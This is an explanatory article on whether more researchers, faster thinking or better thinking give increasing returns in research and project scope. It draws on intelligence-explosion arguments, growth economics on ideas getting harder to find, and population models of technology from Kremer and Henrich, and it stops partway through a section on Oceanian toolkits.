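# Whether Greater Cognitive Capacity Yields Increasing Returns in Research and Project Scope

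## What does it mean for cognitive capacity to have increasing returns?

Cognitive capacity is what a person, group or machine has available for thinking. It has increasing returns when output grows by a greater proportion than capacity does, as when a laboratory doubles its staff and makes more than twice as many discoveries. Returns are constant if discoveries exactly double, and diminishing if they less than double. A related question is whether a larger, faster or more able effort can finish projects that a lesser one could not, however much time it had. Economists and people who study science have long asked both questions. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made them pressing, because raising and training a human researcher takes more than two decades, while a firm that has trained one AI model can run as many copies as its computers will hold.

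### Where the question comes from

The best-known claim about such returns comes from the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

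The claim that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on an assumption about returns. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more able than itself, ability grows without limit, like money at compound interest. If each gain is instead half the one before, starting at 10 per cent, ability levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine's. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers called the assumption needed for an explosion the "proportionality thesis". As quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), it holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

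Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, made a distinction that Good had not, between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs much faster than a human one, and "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of such a life would produce any human insight. If not, extra speed yields no returns on some problems, though it may on others.

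The philosopher Nick Bostrom added large groups to the list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, though it is not necessarily faster at other work.

### Number, speed and quality

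Cognitive capacity comes in three forms: the number of thinkers, how fast they think and the quality of their thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, which are making more cakes, finishing each cake sooner or making better ones.

How much each form helps depends on the task. According to the guide, a person who works at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one, and how much sooner would depend on how much they vary and how well they divide the search. Bostrom expected such differences to matter less in the long run, since each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others.

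We can define what it means to double the number of researchers or the speed at which they think, but the quality of their thinking has no natural unit. Anyone who wants to measure the returns to quality must first choose a proxy, such as IQ, a test score or a chess rating, and whether the returns appear to increase can depend on that choice.

### Measuring returns with an elasticity

Economists express returns as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. If the elasticity ε is the same at every size, multiplying capacity by *m* multiplies output by *m* to the power ε. Doubling capacity therefore multiplies output by 1.41 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 2 at an elasticity of 1 and by 2.30 at an elasticity of 1.2. The differences compound, so ten doublings multiply output by 32, 1,024 and 4,096 respectively.

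| Elasticity | Returns | Output when capacity doubles | Output after ten doublings (1,024 times the capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Diminishing | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.2 | Increasing | 2.30 times | 4,096 times |

Diminishing returns may still be worth having. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times the effort produces about 32 times the output, and someone will pay for that if the discoveries are valuable enough and the extra capacity is cheap enough.

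An elasticity also depends on which other inputs grow. In economic theory, "returns to scale" describe how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. If only the number of researchers doubles, more people have to share the same equipment. Suppose output has an elasticity of 0.6 to researchers and 0.6 to equipment. Doubling only the researchers multiplies output by 1.52, which is a diminishing return, while doubling both multiplies it by 2.30, which is an increasing return.

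### Discoveries, test scores and project scope

People who argue about returns often have different outputs in mind. Some mean the rate of discovery, or the number of useful new results per year. Others mean the score on a fixed task, such as an unchanging set of exam questions. Still others mean project scope, the largest or longest project that a system can finish at a given success rate, such as 50%.

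A fixed test has a maximum score, so returns measured by that score must diminish near the top, whatever happens to the underlying ability. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, ten times the computing power adds only about one or two percentage points at the upper end, on a curve that flattens out near 95 per cent. This matters to a developer who wants a higher MMLU-Pro score, but it is weak evidence about what the same models could do on work that has no such limit.

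Project scope can move quite differently in the very same system. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered a task of many steps in which each step succeeds with probability *p*, that probability stays constant, and a single error ruins the whole. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p* to the power *t*, and the longest task that the system completes at a success rate *s* has

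H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. Set *s* at one half. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right can manage about 69 steps, and a system that gets 99.9 per cent right can manage about 693. On a test of single steps the improvement is worth nine-tenths of a percentage point, and in project scope it is worth a factor of ten.

The gain looks even more abrupt to someone who needs a particular project finished. If the project has 500 steps, the small gain in accuracy raises the chance of completing it in a single attempt from under 1% to about 61%. The formula illustrates a mechanism but doesn't predict how any real system will perform, because people and machines can notice and fix their errors, and because accuracy can drift. In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues found that several language models became less accurate as a task went on.

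Skill can also compound through planning. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a weaker programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long on each step. The project takes four times as long, and more layers of planning multiply the delay further.

Thresholds also complicate arguments about cost. The philosopher Toby Ord has written a series of essays on how much computing power each gain in AI performance requires. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum reply, largely accepts his argument as it applies to widespread everyday use, but argues that it would fail if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The reply leaves open whether this is the case.

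### Effort now, effort over time and feedback

Even when research output is measured in discoveries, the question of whether research has increasing returns can mean three things. The first is how much faster this year's results would come if twice as many people worked on a problem this year, which depends on how much they repeat or obstruct one another's work. The second is how much further a field's technology would get if the field doubled its cumulative effort, which also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The third is about feedback, where the output is itself new capacity, as when AI research produces AI systems that do research.

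The answers can differ within one field. Ten chemists working on one problem may make only three times as much progress in a year as a single chemist, an elasticity of about 0.48. Chemistry may still advance steadily for a century because the number of chemists keeps growing. Neither fact shows what would happen if advances in chemistry themselves increased the number of chemists.

Yudkowsky argues for large returns from feedback, but he also sets out the opposing case with a formula. If an amount of cognitive work *w* yields an improvement of log(*w*), reinvesting that improvement yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing and the improvement levels off.

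However, the formula adds improvement to work as if both were measured in the same units, and the size of the gain depends heavily on that assumption. With a base-2 logarithm, 1,000 units of work give about ten units of improvement, which is negligible if the units are the same. But if each unit of improvement is a doubling of capacity, ten units make capacity about a thousand times as large.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

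Chess illustrates the difficulty. Players are usually rated on the Elo scale, which *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains is the logarithm of playing strength. Ignoring draws, a player with three times an opponent's strength wins three games for every one the opponent wins. Suppose, for illustration, that a program's strength doubles whenever its computing power doubles, and that it starts out equal to an opponent whose strength stays fixed.

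| Computing power | Playing strength | Lead in Elo points | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 120 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 241 | 80% |
| 16 | 16 | 482 | 94% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,204 | 99.9% |

Every column describes the same program playing the same opponent. Each doubling of computing power adds 120 Elo points, so the returns in playing strength are constant per doubling, but each further point takes more computing power than the last. The number of games won barely rises after the first few doublings.

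Yudkowsky observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in the Elo ratings of chess programs, which is a case of diminishing returns. He also observes that Intel's spending on new chips grew exponentially, while the power of the chips grew exponentially with a shorter doubling time. If spending alone caused this growth, the elasticity of chip power with respect to spending is above 1, which means increasing returns. From these and other cases, he concludes that no single law governs the returns to cognitive investment.

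How returns appear on a chart depends on the scale of the horizontal axis as well as the vertical one. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published charts showing accuracy in a mathematics competition rising along a nearly straight line as computing power increased. The axis for computing power was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power by about the same factor. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord interprets the charts as evidence of severe diminishing returns.

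Scales that combine many tests also have an arbitrary zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a single capability number for each of 179 AI models from their scores on 38 tests, assuming that a model's score follows an S-curve as its capability rises past the difficulty of the test. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 at 2.65, a rise of 66 per cent. But the statistical model fits just as well if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount. Adding 10 to all of them reduces the rise to 9 per cent, so percentage changes on such a scale, and hence elasticities, have no meaning.

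Ho and colleagues found that equal steps on the scale roughly correspond to equal multiplications of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By their formula, the time horizon increases by a factor of about 48 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The scale used to measure capability can determine whether one AI developer appears to keep its lead over another. Fogelson and colleagues compared a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed and who gains only from the better hardware and methods that both share. They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap between the two eventually closes, though it may widen first. They also plotted one trend in time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in two ways.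 The developer with the growing budget kept its lead in time horizon, but its lead in the chance of completing a task of fixed length shrank towards zero. They present the plots as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

The right measure depends on what the user wants from the system. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Once the agent is nearly always correct, a better model does little more for her. The other wants to hand over the longest job she can with an error rate she can tolerate, so she keeps benefiting as models improve.

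Financial returns need not follow either engineer's curve. If a contract goes to whichever model performs best, a tiny lead earns its developer the whole sum. Further scaling may also bring large technical gains without a proportionate economic return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its improvement matched the scaling laws, the regular relations between computing power and technical performance.

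## Do more researchers make discoveries proportionally faster?

Cognitive capacity is easiest to measure by counting researchers, and economists have built much of modern growth theory on the link between that number and technological progress. In that theory, research can have diminishing returns while the economy that uses its results has increasing returns.

### Why ideas bring increasing returns

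The starting point, which the economist Paul Romer set out in 1990, is that any number of people can use an idea at the same time. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains it with a car factory. A firm whose factory makes 100 cars a day can make 200 by building an identical factory with the same number of workers. It must pay for the additional machines and workers, but it does not need to design the car again or reinvent the assembly line.

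Doubling a firm's workers and machines doubles its output even if its stock of ideas stays the same. If the firm also improves its design, output more than doubles. Production therefore has increasing returns to scale when ideas are counted as an input.

Nonrivalry also makes an idea worth more in a larger economy. If engineers find a way for each factory to build five more cars a day, the same work adds five cars a day in a country with one factory and 5,000 in a country with 1,000 factories.

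Romer also needed an assumption about how quickly ideas accumulate. He used the equation

dA/dt = δ R A

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time, R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive research is. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the growth rate of technology for as long as the extra researchers stay at work. A country growing at 2% a year would move to 4%, and after 35 years its technology would be about four times its starting level instead of twice.

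### Jones's correction

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that nothing like this had happened. The United States had employed more and more researchers for decades, and its growth rate had stayed roughly the same. He proposed a more general equation, which later authors write as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A, R and δ are defined as before. The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, is the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to research effort at a given moment. Duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes", pushes λ below 1. The exponent β, idea difficulty, is how fast further proportional progress gets harder as technology advances.

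Past discoveries can help researchers by giving them better tools, or hinder them by using up the easier problems. If β is 0 and λ is 1, the equation is Romer's. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher's absolute contribution to technology grows as technology advances, but their percentage contribution shrinks. If β is above 1, both shrink.

The effect of λ is immediate. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make discoveries about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as fast at that moment.

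The effect of β takes time to appear. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, and a country permanently doubles its population, including its researchers. Technology at first grows twice as fast as before. But further progress gets harder as technology pulls ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Once it is 26% ahead, each researcher produces half the proportional progress, because 1.26 cubed is 2. This offsets the doubling of the workforce, so growth returns to its old rate and technology stays 26% ahead.

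The country also has twice as many workers, and all of them use the better technology. If machines and buildings double along with the workforce, total output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5. The elasticity of output with respect to population is therefore about 1.33, so the economy has increasing returns even though research has strongly diminishing ones.

In Jones's model, technological growth gradually fades unless research effort keeps growing. The long-run growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so with λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort growing 4.5% a year sustains technological growth of 1.5% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year, and argues that this rate would rise enormously once AI systems did as much thinking as people do.

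### How much more research does the same growth take?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested Romer's assumption by calculating research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If Romer was right, this ratio should stay constant over time.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers instead of counting them directly. In most cases, it divides spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This method gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

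Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort at the main semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers rose by a factor of 18, a figure Bloom and colleagues (2020) repeated in the published article. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

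The other cases mostly show the same pattern. The table gives selected results from the 2017 working paper.

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β, if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (research on seeds only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
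| Corn yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Years of life saved from heart disease (per clinical trial) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |

Bloom and colleagues measured progress across the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They calculated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

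Research productivity has not always fallen. In cotton, it rose slightly when the measure included research on crop protection. In cancer research, it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. Each published clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. New ideas may become easier to find in the early years of a field before they become harder to find.

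A fall in research productivity does not by itself show how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β in the study. Their research productivity fell because the industry kept expanding its research effort, and it did so because better chips were so valuable. If λ is 1, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise the number of transistors per chip 32-fold, but economy-wide productivity by only about 23%.

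Comparisons of β also depend on how progress is measured. If a chip's usefulness grew a tenth as fast as its transistor count, measuring progress by usefulness instead of transistor count would raise β from 0.2 to 2.

Some economists had defended Romer's assumption by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of product. If researchers spread out over more products, the number working on each product and their research productivity might stay the same. Bloom and colleagues tested this argument on narrow cases such as corn and computer chips, and found that research effort had risen within single products as well. Figures for the whole economy show a large decline in research productivity. Because they include entirely new areas, they are evidence against the opposite argument, that each product runs into diminishing returns while inventors keep opening up new areas.

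They also followed 469 firms listed on US stock markets across three decades. Research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell about ninefold on average and rose at only 12% of the firms. This evidence is weaker than the case studies because a firm's sales can grow or shrink for many reasons unrelated to research.

### Do the figures measure ideas?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage, and acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on their working paper, asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

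For chips, the result depends on whether progress is measured as percentage growth or as transistors added. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they rose about three-million-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold even as percentage growth per researcher fell. Measuring absolute gains does not reverse the decline in most of the other cases. Corn yields rose far less than research effort did, so each researcher added fewer bushels per acre as well as a smaller percentage. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted approvals instead of percentage growth, and approvals per researcher still fell.

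Another objection is that growth depends on more than ideas. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who develop better seeds that farmers do not buy, perhaps because they have not heard of them or because switching is risky. Crop yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall, even though the breeders were as inventive as ever.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the discovery of ideas from their effect on growth. They used patents as their measure of ideas and linked US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. So did "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

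They also estimated what happens when a firm increases its own R&D spending. The elasticity of patents to spending rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s, so a firm that doubled its spending could expect about 20% more patents in the earlier period and about 39% more in the later one. These estimates are associations and do not prove that the spending caused the patents. They are evidence against the claim that research has become less productive, but both elasticities are well below 1, so returns to research within a firm are still diminishing.

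Whether patents can settle the dispute depends on how much a typical patent adds to technology. If each patent raises technology by a fixed percentage, steady or rising patents per researcher contradict Bloom and colleagues' finding. If each adds a fixed amount, the two findings are compatible, because a fixed amount is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Many ideas are also never patented, and Fort and colleagues point out that these may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. They also found that the link between a firm's patents and its growth had not weakened over time, which makes it less likely that patents have become more trivial.

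If ideas are as plentiful as ever, something else must be holding growth back. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which more productive firms no longer win customers from less productive ones as readily as they did. Fort and colleagues raise the possibility that firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas. The Economic Innovation Group, a research institute, notes that the cause of slow growth affects what a large supply of AI researchers could achieve. More researchers can make up for each one finding fewer ideas, but they may do little about obstacles that arise after an idea is found.

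How to measure research effort is also open to dispute. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) added the stock of R&D capital to the calculation and used patent applications as the output. They found that capital and research labour do not substitute easily for each other, and that the output of research labour rose by about 1% a year between 1968 and 2019. In their view, the capital needed to find ideas is scarce, but ideas themselves have not become harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), as summarised by Fort and colleagues, offer another explanation, arguing that average research productivity falls temporarily while research draws in workers who would once have gone into production. Bloom and colleagues' adjustment for wages captures some of this effect, but only to the extent that pay reflects research ability.

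### The burden of knowledge

If the yield per researcher has fallen, one reason may be that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. In work published in 2009, he found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams had grown. The age at which mathematicians first publish in leading journals has also risen.

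Both trends lower output per researcher even if nobody has become less able. Starting original work at 30 instead of 25 cuts the productive years of someone who retires at 65 from 40 to 35, a loss of one-eighth. Researchers can shorten their training by specialising, but then they need colleagues who know the rest, so a project that once took one person takes several.

However, age and team size are indirect evidence. Inventors may start later because degrees take longer or because firms hire differently, and teams may grow because equipment has become more expensive. The burden also depends on each person having to learn a field from the beginning. A trained AI model can be copied along with what it has learned, so this cause of a high β might affect AI researchers less than human ones.

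### Crowded fields

A field may also make poor use of its new ideas because it produces so many. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Chu and Evans argue that readers who cannot keep up fall back on well-known papers, and that new ideas arriving in quick succession compete for attention, so none spreads through the field.

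In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Across all subjects, the list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed much less from year to year in large fields. The estimated correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

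Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier papers it drew on. A disruptive paper replaces its predecessors as the starting point for later research. In larger fields, a much smaller share of papers ranked in the top 5% for disruption.

| Papers published in the field per year | Share of papers in the top 5% for disruption | Implied number of such papers |
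|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

By these estimates, the number of highly disruptive papers still rises with the size of the field, but less than proportionally. A field with a hundred times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, an elasticity of about 0.42.

Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. A field may settle on a few central works because it is maturing, and happen to grow at the same time. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time, and that even experienced scholars cited the best-known papers more often as their field grew, which fits their explanation. But citations measure what scientists pay attention to, not how much they discover. A large field may also progress in small specialities that the subject categories do not separate.

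The burden of knowledge grows with what a field has already discovered, so it acts through β. Crowding acts mainly through λ because it depends on how many people are currently publishing. If half the researchers left, crowding would ease but the burden of knowledge would remain.

### What is known about λ

The long-run record cannot show how large λ is, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. The chip figures fit a λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 as well as they fit a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. Under the first pair of values, researchers do not duplicate each other's work but ideas get harder to find fairly quickly, while under the second, they duplicate a good deal of work but ideas get harder to find more slowly.

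Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations and to 0.75 in a check. They chose 1 partly for simplicity and note that economists have not agreed on a value. They also expect λ to be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one, since a field that doubles in a year has little time to train people or find them separate problems. Michael Kremer, an economist who studied population history, also considered values above 1, which would be possible if researchers helped one another enough.

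Direct estimates are lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour or used statistical methods designed to isolate cause and effect, and were lower in studies that covered only rich countries.

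The next table shows how much faster discoveries would come at each of these values. The value 0.48 is Fort and colleagues' estimate for patents within a firm, which is related to λ but not the same. It leaves out both the duplication when rival firms pursue the same invention and the help that one firm's discoveries give to others.

| λ | Basis | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A hundred times |
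|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average of earlier studies | 1.15 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.48 | Patents within US firms, 2010s | 1.39 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.75 | Bloom and colleagues' check | 1.68 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 1 | Bloom and colleagues' main assumption | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The evidence is weak because nobody can double the number of researchers in randomly chosen fields and compare the results with fields left unchanged. Funders tend to expand fields that already look promising, which makes extra researchers appear more productive than they are. Errors in measuring research effort usually make them appear less productive. Studies also use different measures of effort, and a value of λ for spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, may not apply to researchers alone.

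Estimates from past data also come mostly from gradual changes. The last column of the table extends them to a sudden hundredfold increase, which no large field of human research has experienced.

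## Have larger populations achieved what smaller ones could not?

Human populations have differed in size by much more than a hundredfold. Some were isolated from one another for thousands of years, so each had to rely on its own people to invent or preserve technology.

### More people, more ideas, more people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) built a model in which a larger population produces more ideas, which in turn allow the population to grow. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everyone can use the invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population. This is Romer's equation with the total population in place of the number of researchers.

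The model also assumes that better technology leads to more people. In a farming society with a fixed amount of land, an improvement such as a better plough first makes people richer. They then raise more children, until each person has no more than before. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this assumption across countries for the years 1 to 1500. They found that better technology and more productive land made populations denser but had no clear effect on living standards.

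Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of population = g p / (1 − α)

where p is the population, g is how inventive each person is and α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour. The growth rate is proportional to the population itself, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Taken literally, the population becomes infinite on a definite date. Kremer recalls that three engineers fitted a similar equation in 1960 and concluded, presumably in jest, that the date would be Friday 13 November 2026.

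For most of history, world population has roughly grown faster as it has become larger. By Kremer's figures, it grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The estimates before 200 BC rest on archaeology instead of censuses, but growth was then so slow that even large proportional errors barely change the fitted relationship.

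### Where the pattern broke down

After the 1960s, population growth slowed while the population kept rising. Kremer's line implies growth above 4% a year for today's population of more than 8 billion, but the actual rate is below 1%. He argues that technology eventually improved faster than people could multiply, so incomes rose, and that richer families chose to have fewer children.

The other half of the argument had the same problem that Jones had found in Romer's equation. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% a year to 2% over the nineteenth century, but it did not rise as fast as population in the twentieth, when population more than tripled.

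Kremer therefore turned to Jones's more general equation, in which further progress can get harder. He looked for values of λ and β that fit both the long acceleration before modern times and the steady growth since. Assuming that technology now grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and that α is two-thirds, he got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6.

A λ of 1.2 would mean increasing returns, but it measures something different from the much lower direct estimates for research. Kremer's λ applies to everyone alive, so it can include the benefits of larger markets and finer specialisation as well as the effect of having more inventors. The estimate also assumes that one equation, with the same parameter values, describes both Stone Age hunters and modern economies.

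### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test compares regions that were cut off from each other, so it doesn't require a long series of population estimates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised sea levels, which flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

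| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

Kremer ranks the technology of the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania in 1500 in the same order as their land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked several of the mainland's tools. The people of Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

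If technology had nothing to do with size, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. That is suggestive, but there are only four regions, and they also differed in climate, soil, and the plants and animals available to farmers. The model predicts the regions' ranking better than their population densities. When Kremer set it to match the density of the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated figure.

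Slow invention could explain why Tasmanians never developed some tools. It cannot explain why they stopped making tools that their ancestors had made.

### How a small population can lose a skill

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism for such losses that assumes no difference in intelligence between populations. For example, if everyone in a group tries to copy the best net-maker, most will make worse nets than the expert does, because watching an expert does not reveal everything the expert knows. A few will make better ones, through luck or experiment, and the next generation will copy whoever is now best.

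When many people try to copy something, at least one copy will probably surpass the original, so the standard rises over time. If only a few people try, even the best copy may fall short, and the next generation then starts from a lower standard.

Henrich assumes that the results of copying follow a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. Let *a* be how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill, *b* how widely the results vary, and N the number of learners. The average skill then changes in each generation by

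−a + b (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The rest is the gain from being able to choose the best of N people as the next model. Skill holds steady when the two cancel, which happens at a critical number of learners

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

The ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to pass on. Henrich put the population of Tasmania at European contact at about 4,000. He halved that number because men and women did different work, then excluded children and older people, which left about 800 learners for a typical skill. The table shows the results of his formula for 800 learners and for a pool five times as large.

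| Difficulty of copying (a/b) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 800 learners | With 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +2.3b | +3.9b |
| 7 | 616 | +0.3b | +1.9b |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.7b | +0.9b |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.7b | −0.1b |

When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, the easier skills keep improving, though more slowly, but a skill with a ratio of 8, which had been improving slowly, starts to decline. The decline stops when people settle on a simpler version that is easier to copy.

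The model has a sharp threshold and strongly diminishing returns. One population can keep a tool indefinitely while a slightly smaller one cannot, however many generations it has. The gain depends on the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the number of learners adds about 0.7b to the rate of improvement. Having a thousand times as many learners adds only about 7 to the highest difficulty ratio a population can sustain.

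### What happened in Tasmania

The archaeological record fits the model in several respects. People in Tasmania were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for a skill that is easier to pass on. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

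Henrich tested whether Tasmanians gave up tools because they were no longer worth making in their climate. He compared Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar or colder climate and also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians used bows, harpoons, nets and sewn bark canoes. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

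Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the Tasmanian evidence. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to make and which they should have lost first if the model were right.

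Henrich's longer list includes fishing gear and warm clothing, but it mixes tools that Tasmanians lost with tools they may never have had. Even the loss of fishing is uncertain, since the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from seals' stomachs. The contrast with the mainland holds either way, but it could have arisen because mainland Australians invented more after the separation, which is Kremer's mechanism rather than Henrich's.

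### Toolkits in Oceania

One island is too little evidence, so anthropologists have compared many societies. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools that ten Pacific island populations used around the time of early European contact. Islands suit this comparison because their populations are easier to tell apart than those of neighbouring groups on a continent. Kline and Boyd also scored each tool by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scores 1 and a baited bamboo crab trap scores 16, in an example the journalist Matt Ridley takes from their work.

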